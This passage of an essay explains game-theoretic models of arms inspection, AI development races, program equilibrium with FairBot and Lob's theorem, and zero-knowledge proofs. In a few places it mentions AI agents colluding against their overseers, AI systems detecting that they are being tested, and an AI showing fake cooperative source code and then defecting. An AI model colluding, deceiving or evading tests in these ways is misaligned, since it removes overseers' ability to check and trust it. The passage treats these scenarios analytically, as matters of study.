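| Third game | 0 | 0 | 1, by revealing part |

The poacher and the army differ in whether the opponent can use what it learns. That question is useful for any inspection, but the theorem assumes pure conflict and a secret on only one side. In Geneva both sides had secrets. Sorin notes that the endlessly repeated game may then have no value, meaning that the most one player can guarantee itself is less than the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. The same can happen with one-sided secrets if the players care about something other than their average payoff. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) allow any payoff rule that depends only on the long run. They prove that the informed player can still guarantee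 itself the concavified amount, but give an example in which its opponent can't hold it to that amount.

Arms control also offers both sides something to gain. Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns studied this in their last report, in 1968, and found that incomplete information, lack of trust and the possibility of cheating can make cooperation impossible in equilibrium even when it would be better for both. Where agreement is possible, it may proceed through rounds of partial disclosure and lotteries that neither side controls. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* shows that, for patient players, a finite number of disclosures can come close to any equilibrium payoff. Each side must always expect at least what it could secure alone, and the informed player must never gain by acting as if it were in the other situation.

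### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman model a case where both sides would gain from a deal. State B can arm, and state A can watch B and respond. The states divide disputed issues worth 1 per period, and each values a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, the issues are worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 over all periods. Each period runs as follows.

1. A receives a signal about whether B invested in arms in the previous period.
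2. A offers B a share of the disputed issues, or else takes a costly step such as an attack or an arms build-up, which ends the game in conflict.
3. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also leads to conflict.
4. If B has accepted, it decides whether to invest in arms. Investing costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and A sees any success at once.

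If B invested and failed, A's signal exposes the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. The signal never gives a false alarm. Once B has armed, A and B can only bargain or fight.

Suppose λ = 0.1 and *k* = 0.1, and that conflict is worth the following amounts. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | A's value from conflict | B's value from conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **B unarmed and closed** | 5.9 | 3.5 |
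| **B newly armed** | 1.5 | 8.0 |

The rows add up to less than 10 because conflict is wasteful. Arming would strengthen B's position in any later bargaining, so without a deal B invests. It gives up 0.1 for an expected benefit of 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 3.5), or about 0.41.

A can fight, which is worth 5.9, or tolerate B's arming. B's investments cost 0.53 on average before one succeeds, so 9.47 of the 10 is left to divide. B won't accept less than the 3.5 it could get from conflict. It could also accept nothing and go on investing, but by the formula in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman, that is worth only 3.26. A therefore keeps 5.97, slightly more than it would get by fighting, and tolerates the arming. The 0.53 that B spends on arms is the surplus *S* that a deal could save.

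In this situation, A knows that B is arming, but B still does not allow monitoring because secrecy preserves its chances in a conflict.

In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, B promises not to arm, A offers better terms in return, and A relies on its own spies and satellites. Such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*),

where τ is the detection probability with B closed, *W* is what conflict is worth to B once it has armed (8), and *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses (3.5). The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which comes to about 0.31. The left side is the most that A can offer B for complying, multiplied by the chance that cheating would cost B this reward. B loses the reward if its investment succeeds and A sees the weapons, or if the investment fails and the signal exposes it. With these numbers, the condition holds when τ is at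 least about 0.60.

This is the threshold *g* / (*g* + *L*) again. If A offers B the best terms it can, then compared with complying, B gains about 0.26 from an attempt that the signal would miss and loses about 0.17 from one that it would expose. The threshold is therefore 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.17), or about 0.60.

Closed deals are more feasible for weapons that are easy to see from outside, such as warships, and for limits where a single violation matters little. A limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less watching than a total ban, since one secret warhead changes the balance of power much less when there are already a hundred.

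If A's own intelligence falls short of 60%, B can let inspectors in. An open deal has to meet two conditions. The first is the inequality above, with the higher detection probability that access allows. (If access makes conflict A's best response to cheating, *S* and *V* have to be recalculated from what conflict is worth to each side when A has access.) The second is

1 + δ*M* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ),

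where *M* is what conflict is worth to A while it has access, and *V* is still 3.5.

The second condition is easier to understand as a division of the 10. B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly. At the moment B does so, this option is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3.5), or about 3.46, to B. The deal's benefits begin in the next period, so B's share must be worth 3.46 / 0.9, or about 3.84, at that point to keep B from doing this. That leaves A with at most 6.16. If inspections raise the value of conflict to A above 6.16, A would rather use what it has learned than honour the deal.

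The table shows how three inspection regimes would fare.

| What conflict is worth with access (A, B) | Detection needed | Open deal |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9, 3.5 (inspectors learn nothing useful) | 60% | possible |
| 6.1, 3.3 | 55% | possible |
| 6.3, 3.1 | – | impossible |

In the second row, a little collateral information helps because A can threaten a harsher punishment and so needs to catch B less often. In the third row, A's prospects have improved by less than 7%, but no detection probability can preserve the deal.

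The deal fails because A, the monitor, cannot credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors see. B therefore keeps them out, and A then has no way to trust B, even though both would prefer the deal to what follows. The appendix shows that the main results also hold when both states can arm and monitor each other.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections had no military use, some open deal would always be possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat. Suppose A's inspectors were certain to catch cheating. If B cheated, it would be in the same position as if it had armed openly without a deal, and A would respond at the same speed. The deal would leave neither side militarily worse off, and it would save them the cost of arming and responding. A can share that saving with B, so A need not rely on punishment alone to deter B from cheating.

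This result depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that periods are short, so that B can't get far between one signal and the next. If B's chance of success per period were 20% instead of 10%, with everything else in the example unchanged, even certain detection wouldn't be enough. A would fight without a deal, so the surplus would be 0.6. B's temptation would be 0.71, while the left side of the inequality could not exceed 0.54. A would have to look more often, which may well reveal more.

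How much inspectors learn beyond what they came to check depends on what they are looking for and where. Plants that make the material for nuclear weapons are few, large and slow, so a ban on production is comparatively easy to inspect. Turning the material into a weapon is a smaller job that could happen at many military bases and pass for ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors in a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants learn little that isn't already public, but in a closed country where the army runs the plants, they may discover how weak the economy is or how divided the officers are. Coe and Vaynman trace this pattern through Iraq's weapons programs, the Cold War and the arms talks between the world wars.

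### When the dangerous fact is compliance

A check that revealed only whether B was complying would remove Coe and Vaynman's obstacle, but it would not help if complying was what made B vulnerable. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study a small power that may try to acquire advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. The inspectors never make a mistake, and a visit costs very little. The small power decides whether to start a weapons program, learns whether it has worked, and then decides whether to let inspectors in. The big power then decides whether to attack.

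The small power doesn't know which kind of big power it faces. A dove won't attack, a hawk will attack regardless, and an opportunist will attack only if the small power is likely enough to be unarmed. The big power doesn't know whether the small power is one of the few that might pass their weapons on to terrorists. If a small power displays its weapons, the big power may mistake it for one of these and attack, so even an armed state may prefer to keep inspectors out.

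A simplified version with invented numbers shows what inspections do. Suppose the big power has a 50% chance of being a dove, a 40% chance of being an opportunist and a 10% chance of being a hawk, and that states which might arm terrorists are too rare to affect the averages. The small power loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 4 if it is attacked while armed. A weapons program lowers its payoff by 1.2 and works half the time. An opportunist gains 1 by attacking an unarmed state, loses 6 by attacking an armed one, and loses 3 by leaving an armed one alone.

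If everyone knows who is armed, an unarmed small power faces attack by opportunists and hawks, and expects to lose 5. An armed one faces attack only by hawks, and expects to lose 0.4. A successful arms program therefore saves it 4.6. Programs succeed half the time, so starting one is worth 2.3 on average. This is well over the cost, so the small power always starts one.

If nobody can tell whether the small power is armed, its weapons can't change the chance of an attack and only reduce the damage when one comes. The small power then starts a program 50% of the time and ends up armed 25% of the time, which leaves an opportunist indifferent between attacking and holding back. Opportunists attack 75% of the time, which leaves the small power indifferent about starting a program.

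| | Everyone knows who is armed | Nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small power is armed | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of attack if it is unarmed | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of attack if it is armed | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of attack overall | 30% | 40% |
| Small power's expected loss | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Opportunist's expected loss | 1.0 | 0.75 |

In this example, ambiguity halves the chance that weapons spread, and every kind of big power prefers it. Hawks and doves have no use for the information and want the small power unarmed. But attacks become more common, because opportunists sometimes attack an armed state they would have left alone if they had known it was armed. The small power ends up slightly worse off. With some other numbers it would gain, and Baliga and Sjöström can't say in general which is more likely.

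The case for ambiguity also depends on what a weapons program costs. If it is expensive enough, the small power won't arm even when everyone can see that it is unarmed, so ambiguity prevents nothing. If it is cheap enough (below 0.3 in the example), the small power arms with or without ambiguity. Hiding substitutes for weapons only when the cost falls between these two levels.

The big power may be able to say which policy it wants. For some costs, there is an equilibrium in which opportunists demand inspections, even though this makes the small power more likely to arm, while hawks and doves both send a conciliatory message. Hawks imitate doves because they too would rather attack an unarmed state. This equilibrium fails if hawks are too common relative to doves, because the small power would then find the conciliatory message alarming.

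This all follows from assuming that the big power can't promise to leave an unarmed state alone. Coe and Vaynman make a similar assumption, but it has different implications for how to design a check. In their model, narrowing an inspection can make it safe, because the inspectors learn whether B is arming but nothing about its air defences. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, even a narrow inspection can be dangerous, because an opportunist needs to know only that the state has no weapons. According to a study of captured Iraqi records that they cite, this is why Saddam Hussein refused to dispel the last doubts about his weapons.

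A state with two adversaries may have to worry about looking strong as well as weak. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a state that faces one adversary inclined to attack if the state is weak and another inclined to strike first if it is building up its strength. Whether the state can keep its strength ambiguous depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

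### Races in which knowledge adds danger

In the models so far, A worries about what B might do with its weapons. A technology can also endanger everyone if its developers are careless, so it matters how information affects the care they take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI. Here *e* measures enmity, and when it equals 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad for the team as a disaster.

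Suppose two teams compete with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. Winning is worth at most 1 to it, so its expected gain is at most ε/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose full safety.

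A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. A weak team takes large risks because it can't win otherwise. But it wins only if its rival is even weaker, so the average risk of disaster is one third.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A team that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% chance of disaster, because if it were any more cautious, the laggard could drop its own precautions and win. Two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so the risk of disaster rises to 5/12.

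The ranking can change when capability counts for less and the teams dislike each other less, as the second row of this table shows.

| Two teams | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, as it is throughout the model. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the top left cell rises from zero to 60%.

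Public knowledge is so dangerous in the first row partly because the highest score always wins, so a competitor that is behind is certain to win if it can edge ahead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-state version of the model, using a number *m* for how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 in the score wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20.

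Making capabilities public then has two effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is stronger when a state with a small lead is nearly certain to win. As luck matters more, cutting corners gains less, and closely matched states become more careful fastest. In one high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues computed, public information was more dangerous than private information only when *m* was above about 6. Complete ignorance was still at least as safe as private information.

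The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the benefit of openness. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by saying that his factories were turning them out like sausages. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The example is good evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival's position can speed up a race. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a bigger build-up doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk of accidents.

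*Safety Not Guaranteed* models the laggard's decision directly. In this model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so news that such a laggard is far behind should be reassuring.

In these race models, the teams learn how far their rivals have got, but they can't make agreements with each other about safety. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy about capabilities can make agreements harder to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because each side can make its conduct depend on the other's.

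The race where the highest score always wins shows the difference. Suppose that two teams know their capabilities, that the leader is 0.2 ahead, and that *e* is 0.5. Without an agreement, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so its expected payoff is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2. If both chose full safety, the leader would still win and get 1, and the laggard would get 0.5. Both would gain from a promise of full safety, but the laggard could break it by secretly cutting its safety level to just under 0.8. It would then win the race and get almost 0.8.

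Here the teams know everything about each other's position but still can't cooperate, because they can't check each other's precautions. Suppose a detected cut in precautions sends them back to the race. The laggard then gains 0.3 if it cheats unseen and loses 0.3 if the leader finds out in time, so a detection probability of just over one half is enough to deter it. The leader gains nothing by cheating, since it wins anyway.

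When capabilities are still private, inspectors who check a laboratory's precautions may learn how advanced its work is. This does no harm while the agreement holds, because both teams are choosing full safety. But if the agreement later collapses, the teams return to a race in which they know each other's capabilities. With the numbers in the first row of the table, the risk of disaster would then be 42%, up from 33% without inspections. With those in the second row, it would be 67%, down from 78%. Whether a safety inspection needs to keep each team's progress secret therefore depends on the race the teams would return to.

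## Promises written as programs that others can read

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B keeps inspectors out because state A cannot credibly promise not to exploit what they see. Suppose A could write its promise as a computer program, let B read it, and leave the decision to the program. B could then work out what A would do in every case, including how A would respond to B's program. Game theorists have studied such exchanges of programs since the 1980s.

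### A program that recognizes its copy

The table shows a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players play only once, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other side's by 3, whatever the other side does. If the players choose actions, both defect and get 0.

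In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), the players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly. Each program can read the other's text before it picks an action. Suppose both players submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If player A submits anything else, player B's program defects and A gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

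Bagwell's follower could ignore a report that the leader had broken its commitment. B can't do that here, because it fixed its response to every possible program when it submitted its own. B also reads the other program without effort or error.

Requiring an exact match causes trouble, however. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make both sides defect. Writing one program in C++ and the other in Python has the same effect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a world of such programs to a war between cliques. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all in advance.

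A more flexible program could run the other side's program to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each run starts another run and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that sometimes cooperates outright and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. If it cooperates outright 1% of the time, a chain of such programs ends after 100 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it. A player that always defects against this program gets 3 in 1% of games and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.03, so it would do much better to cooperate.

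Having programs run each other works less well with three or more players. Each program has to run at least two others, each of which runs two more, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the process may never end.

### How two programs can prove that they will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues study a program they call FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. The proof has to start from agreed axioms that can describe what programs do, such as the standard axioms for arithmetic. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

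Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This is not obvious. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so one might expect both to find no proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. Let S be the sentence "both programs cooperate", and let "provable" mean provable from the axioms.

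1. Suppose S is provable. Each program then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and S is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on the text of the two programs, so a logician could write it out as a formal proof. The axioms therefore prove the sentence "if S is provable, then S".
3. By Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, axioms that prove "if S is provable, then S" also prove S.
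4. So S is provable. Both programs find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem has a short proof, though its conclusion may seem to follow from too little. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. The axioms are strong enough to check proofs, so they also prove that L is provable. Together with L, this gives a proof of S. By step 2, if S is provable, then S is true, so S is true. We have now proved that if L is provable, then S. That statement is equivalent to L, so L is provable, and S follows.

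The same argument can lead to mutual defection if the default changes. Suppose a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of it both defect, although its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, because "both programs defect" is the sentence that follows from its own provability. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when this program meets FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into a proof of the same length, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

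Unlike programs that look for an exact copy, two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues assumed unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch showed that the result also holds when programs consider only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. The search is still impractical because the number of possible proofs grows enormously with their length. Duclaux and colleagues established what their programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

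FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues prefer a variant called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against programs that always cooperate. It is harder to build with a limit on proof length, because it has to prove that another program's proof search would fail. Duclaux and colleagues find that whether two PrudentBots with such limits cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about how long these proofs need to be.

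### What conditional promises can achieve

Promises can depend on each other without computers. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching to a tough one.

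Such promises can also contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each promise depend on the other side's promise rather than on the resulting action. A shop can safely promise to match the price printed in its competitor's advertisement, because that price is fixed before either shop responds.

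The commitment folk theorem describes what two players can achieve with conditional promises. Suppose the players could reach certain average payoffs by coordinating their actions, and each would get at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Then some pair of conditional promises produces those payoffs in equilibrium, even though each player remains free to make no promise and play the original game.

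Some of these bargains need a lottery. Suppose two states can each fight over a territory or give it up. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both give up. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Tossing a coin for the territory would give each state 5 on average, but the loser would rather fight for 2 than accept 0, so the states have to bind themselves before the toss. If their programs could only randomize independently, as in Tennenholtz's version, an equal split would give each state at most about 3.1.

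Kalai and colleagues let the two sides run the lottery themselves. Each side picks a secret number between 0 and 1. They then add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. They could agree that A gets the territory if the result is below one half and B gets it otherwise. A side that picks its number at random knows the lottery is fair, whatever the other side picks.

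### How much has to be visible

The arrangements described so far let each side read the other's whole program. Governments and companies would rarely agree to show that much. An earlier study, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), considered programs that receive only one number, measuring how similar they are. Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a list of programs the other side might have submitted, with a probability for each.

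Each program also has a level of caution. At caution 0.8, a program cooperates if there is at least an 80% chance that the other program is one it would cooperate with. For example, suppose that, given FairBot's information, the other program is another FairBot with probability 50%, an unconditional cooperator with probability 35% and an unconditional defector with probability 15%. The first two add up to 85%, so FairBot cooperates at caution 0.8 but not at 0.9.

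Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the other program that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Picking out one of the eight programs in their library takes three yes-or-no answers if all are equally likely, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about one and a half answers. One program always cooperates and one always defects. Four run the other program against simple opponents and respond to what it does. The last two are FairBot, with a limit on proof length, and its mirror image.

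With full transparency, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and there is another in which the players cooperate some of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each side chooses FairBot at least one time in nine. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended up cooperating fully.

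The next table shows the lowest transparency at which they found a fully cooperative equilibrium. Programs are hard to tell apart under behavioural signals if they act alike against the rest of the library, and under code signals if their source code is similar.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
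| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and caution 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium at transparency 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end up defecting, except in a few narrow ranges where they keep cycling. A side that insists on certainty before it cooperates needs full transparency, but much less is enough if it accepts some risk.

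These figures come from a library of only eight programs and depend on an assumption about proof lengths, which remain an unsolved problem. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but more cautious programs also cooperate at some lower levels and not at others, so there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues were looking for ways to prevent cooperation because they worry that AI agents meant to check one another will collude against the people overseeing them, so for their purposes a low threshold is a bad result.

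They also prove a more general result about what the information has to reveal. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player wants. If both players can do this and neither randomizes over programs, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could replace a cooperative program with an identical-looking one that defects. The other side would still cooperate, so the player would get 3 instead of 2, which means mutual cooperation can't be an equilibrium.

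The deterrence formula gives the same answer. Defecting undetected gains 1, and defecting against a program that detects it loses 2, so the detection probability must be at least one third. That probability is zero if deviations are undetectable, however much else the other side can see. For example, an inspector who tests a program on a known set of cases learns nothing about how it behaves in other cases. Duclaux and colleagues note that this is why it matters whether AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them.

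Conversely, Tennenholtz's equilibrium works even if each side learns only whether the other has submitted the exact program they agreed on. In a library of eight programs, this removes just 18% of the uncertainty about which one the other side submitted. Cryptography offers ways to prove such a fact while hiding the rest of the program.

### Secrets that only a binding promise can unlock

A's program may show what A will do, but it doesn't show whether B can safely tell A its secrets. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies programs that disclose a private fact only if the other side's program commits to using it in an agreed way. Its example is two countries on the verge of war over a territory.

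Suppose the territory is worth 1 and A offers B a share of it. If B refuses, they fight, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 0.1 in the fighting. B's army may be weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance. B knows which it is, but A knows only that there is a 60% chance that it is strong. (These numbers are invented.)

War is worth 0.2 to a weak B and 0.6 to a strong one, and B is strong 60% of the time. A could offer 0.6, which B would always accept, and keep 0.4. But A does better on average by offering 0.2. A weak B accepts this, which leaves A with 0.8, and a strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.2, so A gets 0.44 on average. The countries therefore go to war whenever B is strong, although both would be better off with a deal.

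Letting inspectors confirm B's strength would help, but they would also find out which of two places is B's weak point. If A made a surprise attack on the right place, A would gain 0.1 and B would lose 0.3. If A attacked the wrong place, A would lose 0.2. A won't attack if it has to guess, but after an inspection it would know where to attack.

| | A, on average | Strong B | Weak B |
|---|---|---|---|
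| B discloses nothing | 0.44 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B discloses unconditionally | 0.66 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| B discloses only to a program that cannot exploit it | 0.46 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the middle row, A offers B just enough to avoid a war and then attacks the weak point. B foresees this and keeps the inspectors out whether B is strong or weak, so the outcome is the same as in the top row.

In the bottom row, A submits a program that offers B a share equal to B's chance of winning a war and never attacks the weak point. B's program checks A's program and admits the inspectors only if it finds these terms. Everyone does better than in the top row. A weak B can't get a share of 0.7 by posing as strong, because the offer depends on what the inspectors find.

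DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem like the one above for such programs when players have private information. Players that keep to the agreement disclose this information to one another. They withhold it from any player that submits a different program, and they punish that player.

B wouldn't need conditional disclosure if the inspectors could measure its army without finding the weak point. If B were strong, it could then prove its strength safely, so A could conclude from a refusal that B was weak. Coe and Vaynman's remedy of narrower inspections has the same effect. Conditional disclosure is most useful when it is hard to reveal one fact without revealing others. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that this may be true of AI systems, because showing another party the full contents of a neural network could expose weaknesses along with the fact in question.

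Conditional disclosure could also make possible some of the deals that fail in Coe and Vaynman's model, if A's forces were controlled by a program that B could read and that kept A from exploiting what its inspectors learned.

To avoid relying on exact copies, DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's program, which occasionally cooperates outright. With three or more players, they use a shared random signal to stop all the simulated programs at the same time. The programs must not be able to tell whether they are in a simulation, since otherwise they could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real interaction. Cooperating outright creates a small chance of disclosing a secret to a player that intends to exploit it. If that chance is 1%, B's expected loss in the example would be only 0.003, but B may not accept the risk if its survival depends on the secret.

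### Is the code on display the code that runs?

Everything so far assumes that the program B reads is the one that determines what A does. In *Proof of Collusion*, an online discussion of how AI systems might cooperate, a participant, Nisan, imagines an AI that writes a version of FairBot, presents it as its own source code, waits for the other side to cooperate, and then defects. A therefore has to prove both that the program it shows is cooperative and that this program controls its actions.

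A reply in the same discussion proposes to prove this with hardware. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip, can run known code on data that the machine's owner cannot see. Secure boot checks a machine's software as it starts up, and audits of chip factories could look for hidden changes to the design. With these measures, B has to trust the chip and the people who made and inspected it instead of A's word. The measures work better for an AI system than for a government, because a government's generals can act without using a computer.

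In another proposal from such discussions, the rivals negotiate the design of a new system and build it together, with each side watching every step, so neither has to check what the other's existing code does. They then hand over their resources to the new system and shut down the old ones. They could program it to cooperate only after everyone has handed over their share, so nobody has to risk going first. *How could AIs see each other's source code* compares such a system to the United Nations and other organizations that states set up, fund and monitor for a joint purpose.

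Watching a joint system being built may well be easier than finding out what is hidden in a finished one. But the joint system controls only what the rivals give it, so each would still have to check that the other had kept nothing back, which again means proving an absence. The proposal also remains informal. Its supporters say it replaces courts but not bargaining, so the rivals would still have to agree on what the joint system should do.

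### Which promise, and who makes it first

The folk theorems allow many equilibria and don't determine which one the players will reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, one equilibrium gives each player 2. In another, B always cooperates while A defects 60% of the time, which gives A 2.6 and B 0.2. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, however much each side can see.

Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to choosing from a huge number of contracts in an estate agent's office. The sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They are unlikely to do this by chance, but probably will if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues are also encouraging, since they nearly always settled on full cooperation when it was possible. However, they model large populations that adapt over time, and two great powers may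 get only one attempt.

Talking may not be enough if the sides want different agreements and one of them can commit early. Suppose A publishes a program that defects 60% of the time if B's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. B gets 0.2 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so it accepts. But B could have made the same demand of A. Each side therefore has a reason to bind itself before the other does, which creates a commitment race. If both publish this program, neither program faces an opponent that always cooperates, so both defect and get 0. In the models of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues, the players submit their promises at the same time, so this race does not arise.

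A lottery can settle some of these conflicts. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two people want the same indivisible item, and each can insist on having it or yield it to the other. If exactly one insists, that person gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, they get nothing. They could sign a contract under which each submits the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first person gets the item, and otherwise the second does. Either person can pick a number at random and get 2.5 on average, whatever the other does. But both have to sign before either is committed to insisting.

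Committing early does no harm if the promise is fair. If A publishes FairBot first, B's best response is to cooperate, and both get 2. B can protect itself against an unfair demand by fixing its own program before it reads A's, so that the demand cannot influence its choice. If A expects B to do this, A has no reason to make the demand. But if A makes it anyway and B has already chosen FairBot, both sides defect.

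## Cryptographic proofs that a promise was kept

Players who submit their programs at the same time avoid a commitment race, but rival governments may have no referee they both trust to collect the programs. They can instead exchange sealed commitments, which are coded messages that hide a value and prevent the sender from later revealing a different one. Each government sends a sealed commitment to its program and opens it only after receiving the other's, so neither can tailor its program to the other's.

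Cryptographers require a sealed commitment to be hiding, meaning that the receiver can't work out the value from the message, and binding, meaning that the sender can't open it to two different values. A note in a locked box has both properties if the sender keeps the key and the receiver keeps the box. Kalai and colleagues' lottery also needs sealed commitments, because otherwise the side that announced its number second could pick one that made it win.

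### Proving something about a hidden value

A zero-knowledge proof lets the sender prove a fact about a sealed value without revealing the value. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. An honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier (completeness), a prover with a false claim almost never does (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true (zero knowledge).

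One of their examples concerns square roots. Suppose a prover claims to know a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Its secret is 10, since 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. Anyone could find the secret by trial and error, but if we replace 77 with the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the root. Each round of the proof runs as follows.

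1. The prover picks a random number, say 5, and sends its square, 25.
2. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads it asks for the random number, and on tails for the random number times the secret.
3. On heads the prover sends 5, and the verifier checks that its square is 25. On tails the prover sends 50, and the verifier checks that 50 × 50 and 25 × 23 leave the same remainder. (Both leave 36.)

A prover that doesn't know the secret can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, because dividing one answer by the other would give it the secret. So it fails each round at least half the time. Its chance of passing ten rounds is less than one in a thousand, and of passing twenty is less than one in a million.

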